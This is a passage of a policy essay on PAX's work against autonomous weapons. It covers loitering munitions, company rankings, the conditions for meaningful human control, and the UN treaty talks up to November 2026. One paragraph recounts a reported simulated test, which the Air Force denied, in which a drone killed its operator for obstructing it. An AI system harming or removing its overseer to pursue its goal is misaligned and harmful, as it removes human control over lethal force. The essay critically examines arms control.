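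Slijper recommended much the same measures to arms makers as to technology companies, including ethics reviews and contract clauses. He also recommended that arms makers build human control into the design of their weapons.

### The Warmate 2 and the Brimstone

The "slippery slope" of the title is the idea that a weapon can lose human supervision through a series of small changes. The Warmate, a loitering munition from the Polish company WB Group, is an example. The first version weighed 4 kilograms and could fly for half an hour. WB Group said it could work autonomously, but an operator could check that the object on the screen was a real target. The Warmate 2 is bigger and has daylight and thermal cameras that allow automated targeting. Once someone has indicated a target, it no longer needs a person, although the operator can still abort.

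People still choose a loitering munition's target and may call off the attack. If recognition software chose the target instead, the airframe, cameras and warhead could stay the same, and an outsider could hardly see the difference. Price would not be much of an obstacle, since Poland paid about $28 million for 1,000 Warmates, or roughly $28,000 each. Slijper concludes that loitering munitions are "just one step away" from operating without meaningful human control.

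This shows only that a company could take the step. Often the customer prevents it. DefendTex, an Australian maker of small attack drones, told a journalist that a person stays in or on the loop because Australia's defence ministry has strict rules about autonomy. Slijper himself says the armies to worry about are those without such rules, so a survey of armies' rules might have been more informative than one of companies.

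Slijper repeatedly quotes a 2017 survey of autonomy in weapons by Vincent Boulanin and Maaike Verbruggen of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). They found that nearly all guided munitions use autonomy only to carry out an attack. A person assigns the target, and the weapon finds, follows and hits it. By this test, the Warmate 2 is an ordinary guided weapon, although WB Group calls it autonomous.

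They named one exception, the dual-mode Brimstone, a British missile that aircraft fire at vehicles. Its user can assign it an area and a type of target, and it then searches for a match. SIPRI considered it the only guided munition in service that selected its own targets, and wrote that it had no mode with a human in the loop. The second claim is doubtful, because the two modes are radar and laser guidance, and the Royal Air Force wanted the laser so that a person could pick out the target when civilians or friendly troops were nearby. In radar mode, though, the Brimstone already selects its own targets, which Slijper feared the Warmate would one day do.

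That is a problem for the slippery slope argument. Slijper admits that some weapons in his report "have been in use for years without causing major legal or ethical issues". If the Brimstone is one of them, a weapon is not unacceptable merely because it selects a target without a person. Searching open country for a column of tanks is very different from searching a town. Slijper singles out loitering munitions because they can search for longer and over larger areas, but none of the three questions behind his ranking is about time or place.

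### What the rankings measure

The Brimstone also shows the ranking's main weakness, which is that the best-practice category rewards a company's statements without testing them against its products. Airbus, BAE Systems and Leonardo own the missile's maker, MBDA, and Slijper's table lists the missile under all three. Yet Leonardo is one of his four best-practice companies. It had told him that it was not developing or producing lethal autonomous weapons and that people must supervise autonomous systems. The questionnaire defined the weapons as ones that work "without meaningful human control", and since there was no agreed definition of that either, Leonardo could answer no in good faith.

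Only eight companies gave real answers, so Slijper had to classify 42 companies using his own research. He rated a silent company as high concern if it was working on relevant weapons technology and medium concern if it wasn't known to be. But his table gives an example of an autonomous system for every company except Almaz-Antey of Russia. He must have used a narrower test of relevance, which readers can't reconstruct.

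The ranking is most clearly unfair to China's CASC. According to a footnote, the only public email address PAX could find for CASC bounced, and the company's website had no contact form. PAX still listed CASC among the companies of high concern, partly for failing to answer questions it probably never received. CASC does make loitering munitions and may well have ignored the survey anyway, but its failure to reply isn't evidence of that. Only one American company responded, so the ranking also reflects how willing companies in different countries are to write to a Dutch peace organisation.

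Slijper himself saw another limit of public sources. Arms makers used to advertise "autonomy" as a selling point, but once the public debate began, many added "human in the loop" to the same pages. A brochure can show what a company wants customers to believe about a weapon, but not which mode a soldier used in a particular attack. The reports are good evidence that many companies were working on the components and that few had published a policy. They don't reliably identify who was building killer robots, and "potentially involved" covers everything from a cloud service to a missile.

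### The industry's defence

Slijper reports fairly why companies and armies want autonomy: speed, the ability to work where remote control fails, and the safety of soldiers. PAX's 2011 report had already given the first two reasons. At the UN in 2018, the US government also argued, as Arkin does, that autonomy could help armies follow the law and spare civilians. Not everyone in the industry opposed a ban. In 2019 the federation of German industry, BDI, called for a binding ban on weapons that leave the final decision to attack people to a machine.

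The war in Ukraine greatly strengthened the argument about remote control, because both sides jam each other's drones. The German company Helsing was supplying its HX-2 attack drone to Ukraine in 2025. It says the drone's software can find a target again after losing the data link, and that a person stays in or on the loop for critical decisions. Carrer, Del Monte and Signorelli (2026), in *AI*, place Helsing among the new companies that have grown as private capital and NATO funds flow into European defence technology.

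Helsing's two promises can conflict, because an operator who is "on the loop" needs a working link to stop an attack, and the drone's main selling point is that it works without one. If the operator chose the target before the link failed, the drone is doing roughly what a guided missile does, and Helsing's defence is convincing. If the drone is still searching when the link fails, nobody can stop it from choosing a target. The same applies to the abort function on the Warmate 2. It would therefore be useful to ask companies what their weapons do when they lose contact before anyone has picked a target, but Slijper didn't include this in his questionnaire.

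### Red lines in 2025 and 2026

In February 2025 Google removed the pledge on weapons from its AI Principles, less than seven years after making it. Two of its executives argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies should work with governments on national security. In the current principles, Google promises human oversight and respect for international law. OpenAI had already dropped its general ban on military use in January 2024, though it kept a rule against using its models to develop weapons. The Pentagon has since announced partnerships with Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI worth up to $200 million each, according to Tech Policy Press' *The tech arms race is reshaping our lives and threatening democracy*.

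If Slijper applied his three questions to Google today, he would probably rate it as high concern. Anthropic is harder to rate because it objects that current systems are too unreliable, which would no longer be a reason to refuse once they improve.

Autonomous weapons were only part of Slijper's work in these years. PAX, Oxfam Novib and The Rights Forum sued the Dutch state over exports of F-35 parts to Israel, and in February 2024 an appeals court in The Hague ordered the state to stop them. The Supreme Court told the government in October 2025 to reassess the export licence.

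In 2026, PAX and the British organisation Privacy International published *When algorithms go to war*, which profiles 17 companies, including chip makers such as Nvidia, the big cloud providers, Palantir and Anduril, and the five largest arms producers. Neither organisation credits an individual author when presenting it, so it is unclear what Slijper contributed. In 2019, PAX had singled out Google and IBM as companies that were not building lethal autonomous weapons. IBM and Google's parent company, Alphabet, are among the 17, as suppliers of the technology behind modern warfare.

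A main finding is that companies have abandoned their own red lines, and PAX and Privacy International now want binding rules for companies as well as states. PAX had always wanted a treaty, but in 2019 it also hoped that each new corporate promise would strengthen the norm. Google's reversal suggests that such a promise does little to restrain a company once military contracts become attractive and no law enforces it. In October 2026, Privacy International's *Investigating dual-use technology* found that the technology companies it follows had continued to expand their military work over the previous year, with record contracts.

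A promise never to build autonomous weapons also doesn't cover much of what these companies now sell. A company can keep that promise and still supply software that suggests targets to an officer, who may have only seconds to approve them. Amnesty International's *Joint Statement on Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Warfare* (2026) therefore goes further than Slijper did in 2019 and calls on companies to stop supplying AI for any part of the military "kill chain", whether or not a person makes the final decision.

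## Daan Kayser on human control and the campaign for a treaty

If companies don't keep their promises, the alternative is binding law, which has to specify the weapons it allows. Kayser considers a weapon acceptable only if its user has meaningful human control over it. He wrote two reports that help to clarify what such control means.

*Increasing autonomy in weapons systems* (Kayser, 2021) describes ten systems from six countries, including an Australian drone that soldiers fire from a grenade launcher and a 15-metre Chinese boat with missiles and torpedoes. In most of them a person still approves the attack, and Kayser did not claim that all ten were autonomous weapons. He was interested in the trend towards weapons that can stay out longer, cover more ground, recognise more kinds of target and operate in larger groups. He expected this trend to continue step by step, without a "watershed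 moment". If he is right, no obvious line separates autonomous weapons from other weapons, and a treaty has to describe the control a person must have.

### Predicting and explaining an attack

Kayser and Pletsch (2023), in *Increasing complexity*, start from the law of war, which applies to people and not to machines. Whoever orders an attack must be able to predict its effects, or they cannot judge whether it is lawful. They must also be able to explain it afterwards, or nobody can hold them to account. For this the user needs three things:

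1. A functional understanding of the weapon, especially of what will trigger an attack.
2. An understanding of the place where they use it, including which civilians and military objects are there.
3. The ability to limit what the weapon does, for example its targets, its area and how long it operates.

Kayser and Pletsch compare the first condition to driving. A driver need not understand the engine but must know what the pedals do.

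None of the three conditions requires a person to approve each attack, so a weapon can pick its own target and still be under meaningful human control. Slogans about machines and life-and-death decisions can obscure this. Kayser and Pletsch say that air defence guns such as the Goalkeeper have raised far fewer concerns because they stay in one place, their users are beside them and they fire only at simple targets such as incoming missiles. A gun on a frigate does move, but its crew travels with it.

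### Artificial intelligence, target recognition and swarms

Artificial intelligence mainly undermines the user's understanding of the weapon. When engineers write the rules by hand, they can list what will trigger an attack. A neural network instead learns from thousands of example pictures, and often even its makers can't say which features it relies on. Kayser and Pletsch cite a program for telling huskies from wolves that had learned to look for snow, because most of the wolf pictures had snow in them. A user who has seen such a system work in one landscape can't safely predict what it will attack in another. If the system keeps learning during the mission, even a correct prediction may soon be out of date. The user also has less time to stop a mistake. In a 2020 exercise, the US Army cut the time between detecting a target and firing from 20 minutes to 20 seconds.

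The chapter opens with a weaker example, a US Air Force official's story of a simulated test in which a drone killed its operator for getting in its way. The Air Force denied that the test had taken place. Kayser and Pletsch reply that it could have happened, but an imagined failure is not evidence of how real systems behave.

In automatic target recognition, sensors collect data, software combines and analyses them, and the weapon attacks if the result matches a target profile, a set of conditions that triggers force. A landmine has a very simple profile, such as a weight of more than 10 kilograms. Newer weapons may carry a catalogue of profiles, any of which can trigger an attack unless the user switches it off. The software matches a pattern in the data, not the object itself, so civilians looking for scrap metal on a wrecked tank could die because the wreck still looks like a tank. An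 enemy can also exploit this. In one test, marines got past a recognition system by hiding in boxes or turning somersaults.

Swarms make these problems worse. A user who sends one drone at one target makes one legal judgment, but sending thirty drones may require thirty judgments within minutes. The drones also react to one another, so the group can behave in ways that nobody programmed, and one drone's error can spread to the rest. Some designs have no central controller and need little contact with the operator, which protects the swarm against jamming but leaves the operator fewer chances to intervene. Kayser and Pletsch admit that most "swarms" at military demonstrations are still remotely controlled or follow a fixed programme.

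Kayser and Pletsch propose limits on the number of drones and targets, and a ban on swarms whose behaviour remains unpredictable. They would also ban black-box software from finding and attacking targets, and perhaps ban complex combinations of sensors. They hardly discuss the drawbacks of these last two proposals. A weapon that checks a radar echo against a camera image may be harder to understand than one with radar alone, but it may be less likely to hit a bus. A ban on black boxes would rule out much of modern image recognition. They cite research showing that understandable models can sometimes be just as accurate, but that research draws on a competition in explainable AI rather than on battlefield use.

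### A Kargu near a village

The Kargu, a loitering munition made by the Turkish company STM, shows how the three conditions work together. It weighs 7 kilograms and, according to Kayser, can fly for 30 minutes with a range of 15 kilometres. It can recognise and track targets, and its operator can approve or abort an attack from a portable ground station. STM says that a human should be involved, but Kayser points out that this does not mean the weapon is technically unable to attack without one.

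Suppose an officer wants to destroy some tanks near a village and lets a Kargu attack by itself. If only its range and battery limit it, the drone may strike anything that matches its stored profiles, anywhere in a circle of about 700 square kilometres, at any time in the next half hour. When activating it, the officer does not know what it will hit, where or when, and cannot know who is in that area. The abort button may not help, because Kayser gives the communication range as 5 to 10 kilometres, and more than half of the circle lies outside it.

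Now suppose the officer has just watched video of one field, a square kilometre with three tanks and no civilians. They limit the drone to attacking tanks in that field for five minutes. The area they need to understand is now about 700 times smaller, and what they know about it has to stay accurate for only five minutes. They can predict roughly what will happen without approving the strike, even if the enemy jams the link.

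The three limits do not remove every risk. A tractor at 30 kilometres an hour covers two and a half kilometres in five minutes, so one could drive into the field after the launch. The driver's life would then depend on whether the software can tell a tractor from a tank, so the officer also needs to understand how the software recognises targets. None of the limits would stop the attack if a tank crew climbed out to surrender.

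A Kargu flying without a data link is not necessarily autonomous. In the "fire-and-forget" mode listed in Kayser's data sheet, a person chooses the location by entering the target's coordinates. But the UN report on Libya, which PAX's page on killer robots cites, describes the drones there as having a "fire, forget and find" capability. This implies that they could search for targets themselves, which supports PAX's use of them as an example of autonomous weapons.

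### From a total ban to two tiers

In 2013 the campaign demanded a pre-emptive ban on fully autonomous weapons, and in 2019 Slijper, Kayser and Beck were still asking states simply to ban lethal autonomous weapons. By 2021 PAX wanted a treaty with two parts, which it set out for the Dutch government in the policy brief *Waarom een verdrag voor autonome wapens noodzakelijk is* (Why a treaty on autonomous weapons is necessary), with Kayser as the contact. The brief is undated, but it refers to the CCW's review conference at the end of 2021 as a future event.

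Under this two-tier approach, states would prohibit autonomous weapons that cannot be used with meaningful human control and all those that target people, and regulate the rest. PAX argues that rules covering every weapon that attacks on sensor data will not go out of date as technology changes, but that a total ban with the same scope would include the Goalkeeper. It also argues that armies can get the military benefits of autonomy from weapons under human control. Diplomacy probably influenced the choice too, as Kayser and Pletsch welcome a 2023 statement by 55 states in favour of the same combination of prohibitions and regulation.

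The change is less of a retreat than it looks, because PAX still wants to ban weapons without meaningful human control, which is how the campaign had always defined fully autonomous weapons. PAX now also wants rules for weapons that the old demand didn't cover.

Kayser and Pletsch justify the separate ban on targeting people partly with the argument from dignity that Struyk had made. They add that a person's legal status can change in a moment and that recognition software can be biased, citing error rates of up to 34.7 per cent for darker-skinned women and 0.8 per cent for white men. Those figures come from a study of commercial software that guessed people's gender from photographs, so they are weak evidence of how well a weapon would recognise a soldier.

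The tank's crew pose a harder problem, because a weapon that attacks tanks by itself kills the people inside without anyone having decided that those particular people should die. PAX would allow such a weapon to attack tanks under strict limits, but would forbid it to attack a soldier standing beside one. The legal argument for this distinction is good, because a tank remains a military object while a soldier may surrender. The argument from dignity supports it less well, because the crew still die and a machine still selected the target.

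### What the treaty would contain

PAX groups the measures for regulated weapons into three kinds. Some concern the decision, such as allowing enough time to think about it. Others concern the technology, which must be reliable, give the operator useful information and perhaps allow them to intervene. The third kind limits the operation by restricting how long the weapon is active, where it is used, what it is used against, and how much time may pass between a person's legal assessment and the attack. No single measure is enough, and the right mix depends on the place, since a weapon on the open sea needs less control than one in a city.

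The treaty could also set up a group of international experts to check compliance. PAX compares the treaty with the Chemical Weapons Convention, which controls military uses of chemicals without blocking civilian ones.

### Three objections

The Dutch government held that existing law was sufficient. PAX replies that landmines and cluster munitions should already have been illegal because they cannot distinguish civilians from fighters, yet armies used them for decades until treaties banned them explicitly. States also disagree about how much human control the law now requires. This is a strong answer, but PAX goes too far when it says that the law of war regulates only the use of weapons in wartime. An additional protocol to the Geneva Conventions already obliges states to review new weapons, though many do not seem to do so.

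Others object that nobody can define an autonomous weapon. PAX answers, much as the lawyers at the London conference had, that a working definition is enough to start with and a final one can come later. It prefers the Red Cross's definition, which covers any weapon that selects and attacks targets without human intervention. The Dutch definition covered only weapons that a person can no longer stop after launch, so a manufacturer could escape it by adding an abort button. The government took a "fully autonomous" weapon to be a machine that learns and writes its own rules of behaviour, and PAX remarks that no army would want one.

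PAX is right about the Dutch definitions, but its own proposals also depend on vague words. They require "narrow" target profiles and "sufficient" understanding, and Kayser never says how many square kilometres or minutes are too many. Perhaps no treaty could set such limits. Armies still have to apply the rule of proportionality, though it is just as vague.

The third objection is that rivals will ignore the rules. PAX replies that a treaty creates a norm that also influences states outside it, and that other states often join later. It also argues that any military advantage would be temporary because the weapons spread, and that the Netherlands could defend itself against killer robots without using them. The two-tier approach partly answers the objection, since it would still allow an automatic gun against a missile too fast for human reactions. It is a weaker answer on a front line where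 both sides hunt infantry with drones and jam the links to each other's drones. An army that let its drones choose soldiers by themselves could have a real advantage there, and PAX would forbid its opponent to do the same.

### The Netherlands

The brief was well timed, because in June 2020 the government had asked two advisory councils, one on international affairs (AIV) and one on international law (CAVV), to update their 2015 advice on autonomous weapons. The updated advice, titled *Autonomous weapon systems* (AIV, 2022) in English, differed from the earlier advice mainly in its "emphatic call" for the government to support a ban on fully autonomous weapons. The councils wanted to write the ban into a new CCW protocol. They also recommended regulating "semi-autonomous" weapons and investing in them.

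PAX had some part in this change. The councils cite its warning that the existing rules are too general, and they list Kayser among the 18 named experts they consulted. The list also includes Ekelhof, Struyk's former co-author, who was consulted in a personal capacity. But most of the others came from ministries, the armed forces, NATO, universities and research institutes, and the councils attribute the change to the rapid growth of military investment since 2015.

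They also left out much of what PAX wanted. They kept the definition with the loophole, and their recommendations include no ban on targeting people. Their categories are somewhat inconsistent too. They call a weapon fully autonomous if it selects and attacks targets without further human involvement. They list the Harpy as semi-autonomous, but elsewhere describe it as a munition that "autonomously detects and engages targets", which should make it illegal by their own scale.

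PAX's influence in the Dutch parliament is visible but limited. In a debate published in the official record, Officiële bekendmakingen, Jasper van Dijk of the Socialist Party praised and quoted a newspaper article by Kayser and his PAX colleague Jip van Dort. The party also asked whether the Netherlands should take an initiative outside the CCW, as PAX had urged. But Van Dort had previously worked for the Socialist Party, so the party was unlikely to have been sceptical of PAX's position. In 2019, parliament showed broader concern when it almost unanimously passed a motion by a member of the governing VVD for binding rules on new weapons.

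The Dutch government has moved closer to PAX's view of what human control means. In July 2022 the Netherlands and six other European states told the CCW that commanders and operators must understand a weapon well enough to predict and explain its behaviour. Kayser and Pletsch quote this statement to support their first condition, though the similarity does not show who influenced whom.

The Netherlands also started the REAIM summits on responsible military AI, a softer process than negotiating a treaty. The second summit, in Seoul in 2024, produced a non-binding plan that 61 countries signed, according to a government document published by the Eerste Kamer, the Dutch senate. At the third, defence minister Brekelmans (2026) opened his speech, *Toespraak minister Brekelmans bij Roundtable REAIM*, with the 117 drones that Ukraine had launched from hiding places inside Russia. This example is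 a reason to take the technology seriously, but not necessarily a reason for a treaty.

### The UN talks up to November 2026

By 2019, five years into the CCW talks, states had agreed on eleven guiding principles, which the Dutch councils considered too vague. A few governments used the consensus rule to weaken "meaningful human control" to "human-machine interaction". The 2021 review conference ended without a mandate to negotiate a treaty, and in 2024 the UN General Assembly set up its own consultations.

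In September 2026 the CCW's expert group, under a Dutch chair, agreed on a text. It is non-binding, but diplomats and arms control experts saw it as the most substantial progress in more than a decade, according to The Hague Insider's *Consensus in Geneva* (2026). Løvold (2026), who works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, calls the same text "heavily watered-down" in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. Both judgments can be right, because there had been so little progress before.

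The review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November, and Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed starting treaty negotiations, but the Netherlands had not joined them. Halfway through the week, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 supporters of a binding treaty in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Kayser and Pletsch had already put the number at about 100 in 2023. The two counts may not be comparable, but they don't suggest that support has grown much.

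Løvold describes how the proposal was weakened from its initial form, a mandate to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, "consider and formulate" had been added as an alternative to "negotiate", and some states wanted the text mainly to "clarify" or "codify" existing law, a version of the old Dutch objection. On Friday the protocol became a "framework protocol", a term nobody seemed able to explain, and during the night it became an "instrument" with binding and non-binding parts. At about two on Saturday morning the draft still included "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both. By half past three both had been removed, and states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

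For PAX, the second deletion may matter as much as the first, because "prohibitions and restrictions" nearly summarizes the two-tier approach. Løvold blames both the United States and Russia in his headline, but in his account only Russia objected in the last hours. The United States had helped weaken the text earlier. Reuters' *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026) names Israel as another opponent of binding rules.

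Ziegler (2026) reports in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* that the Swiss chair called the result a significant achievement and the Swiss government welcomed it as a step forward. According to *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (ABC News, 2026), the UN's disarmament chief also praised the result but admitted that it could be viewed less favourably. Although the talks now have a task and a date, the pessimists have the better case, because the instrument may not be binding and any state can still veto it.

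### Leaving the CCW

Neither Kayser nor PAX is known to have reacted publicly to the decision. Stop Killer Robots, to which PAX belongs, said that delay "puts civilians and humanity at risk". The Future of Life Institute went further, writing in the subtitle of *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026), "We must take the issue elsewhere".

PAX had considered this situation in its brief five years earlier. It preferred to have as many states as possible take part, but not if that meant no treaty or a very weak one. In that case, it thought the Netherlands should start another process with like-minded states, as others had done for landmines and cluster munitions. By that standard, it is probably time to leave. PAX has also pointed to the Human Rights Council and the General Assembly as places to continue. The Assembly decides by vote, so a single state could not block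 a decision there.

However, the precedents are weaker than they were in 2021. PAX's *The law of war under pressure* reports that five EU countries are abandoning the landmine treaty because they fear Russia, and that Lithuania left the cluster munitions convention in 2025. It responds that Russia's use of landmines does not legitimise their use by others, but this is a moral argument and these governments' concern is military. A treaty on autonomous weapons made outside the CCW would also probably begin without the United States, Russia and Israel, which produced six of the ten systems in Kayser's 2021 report.
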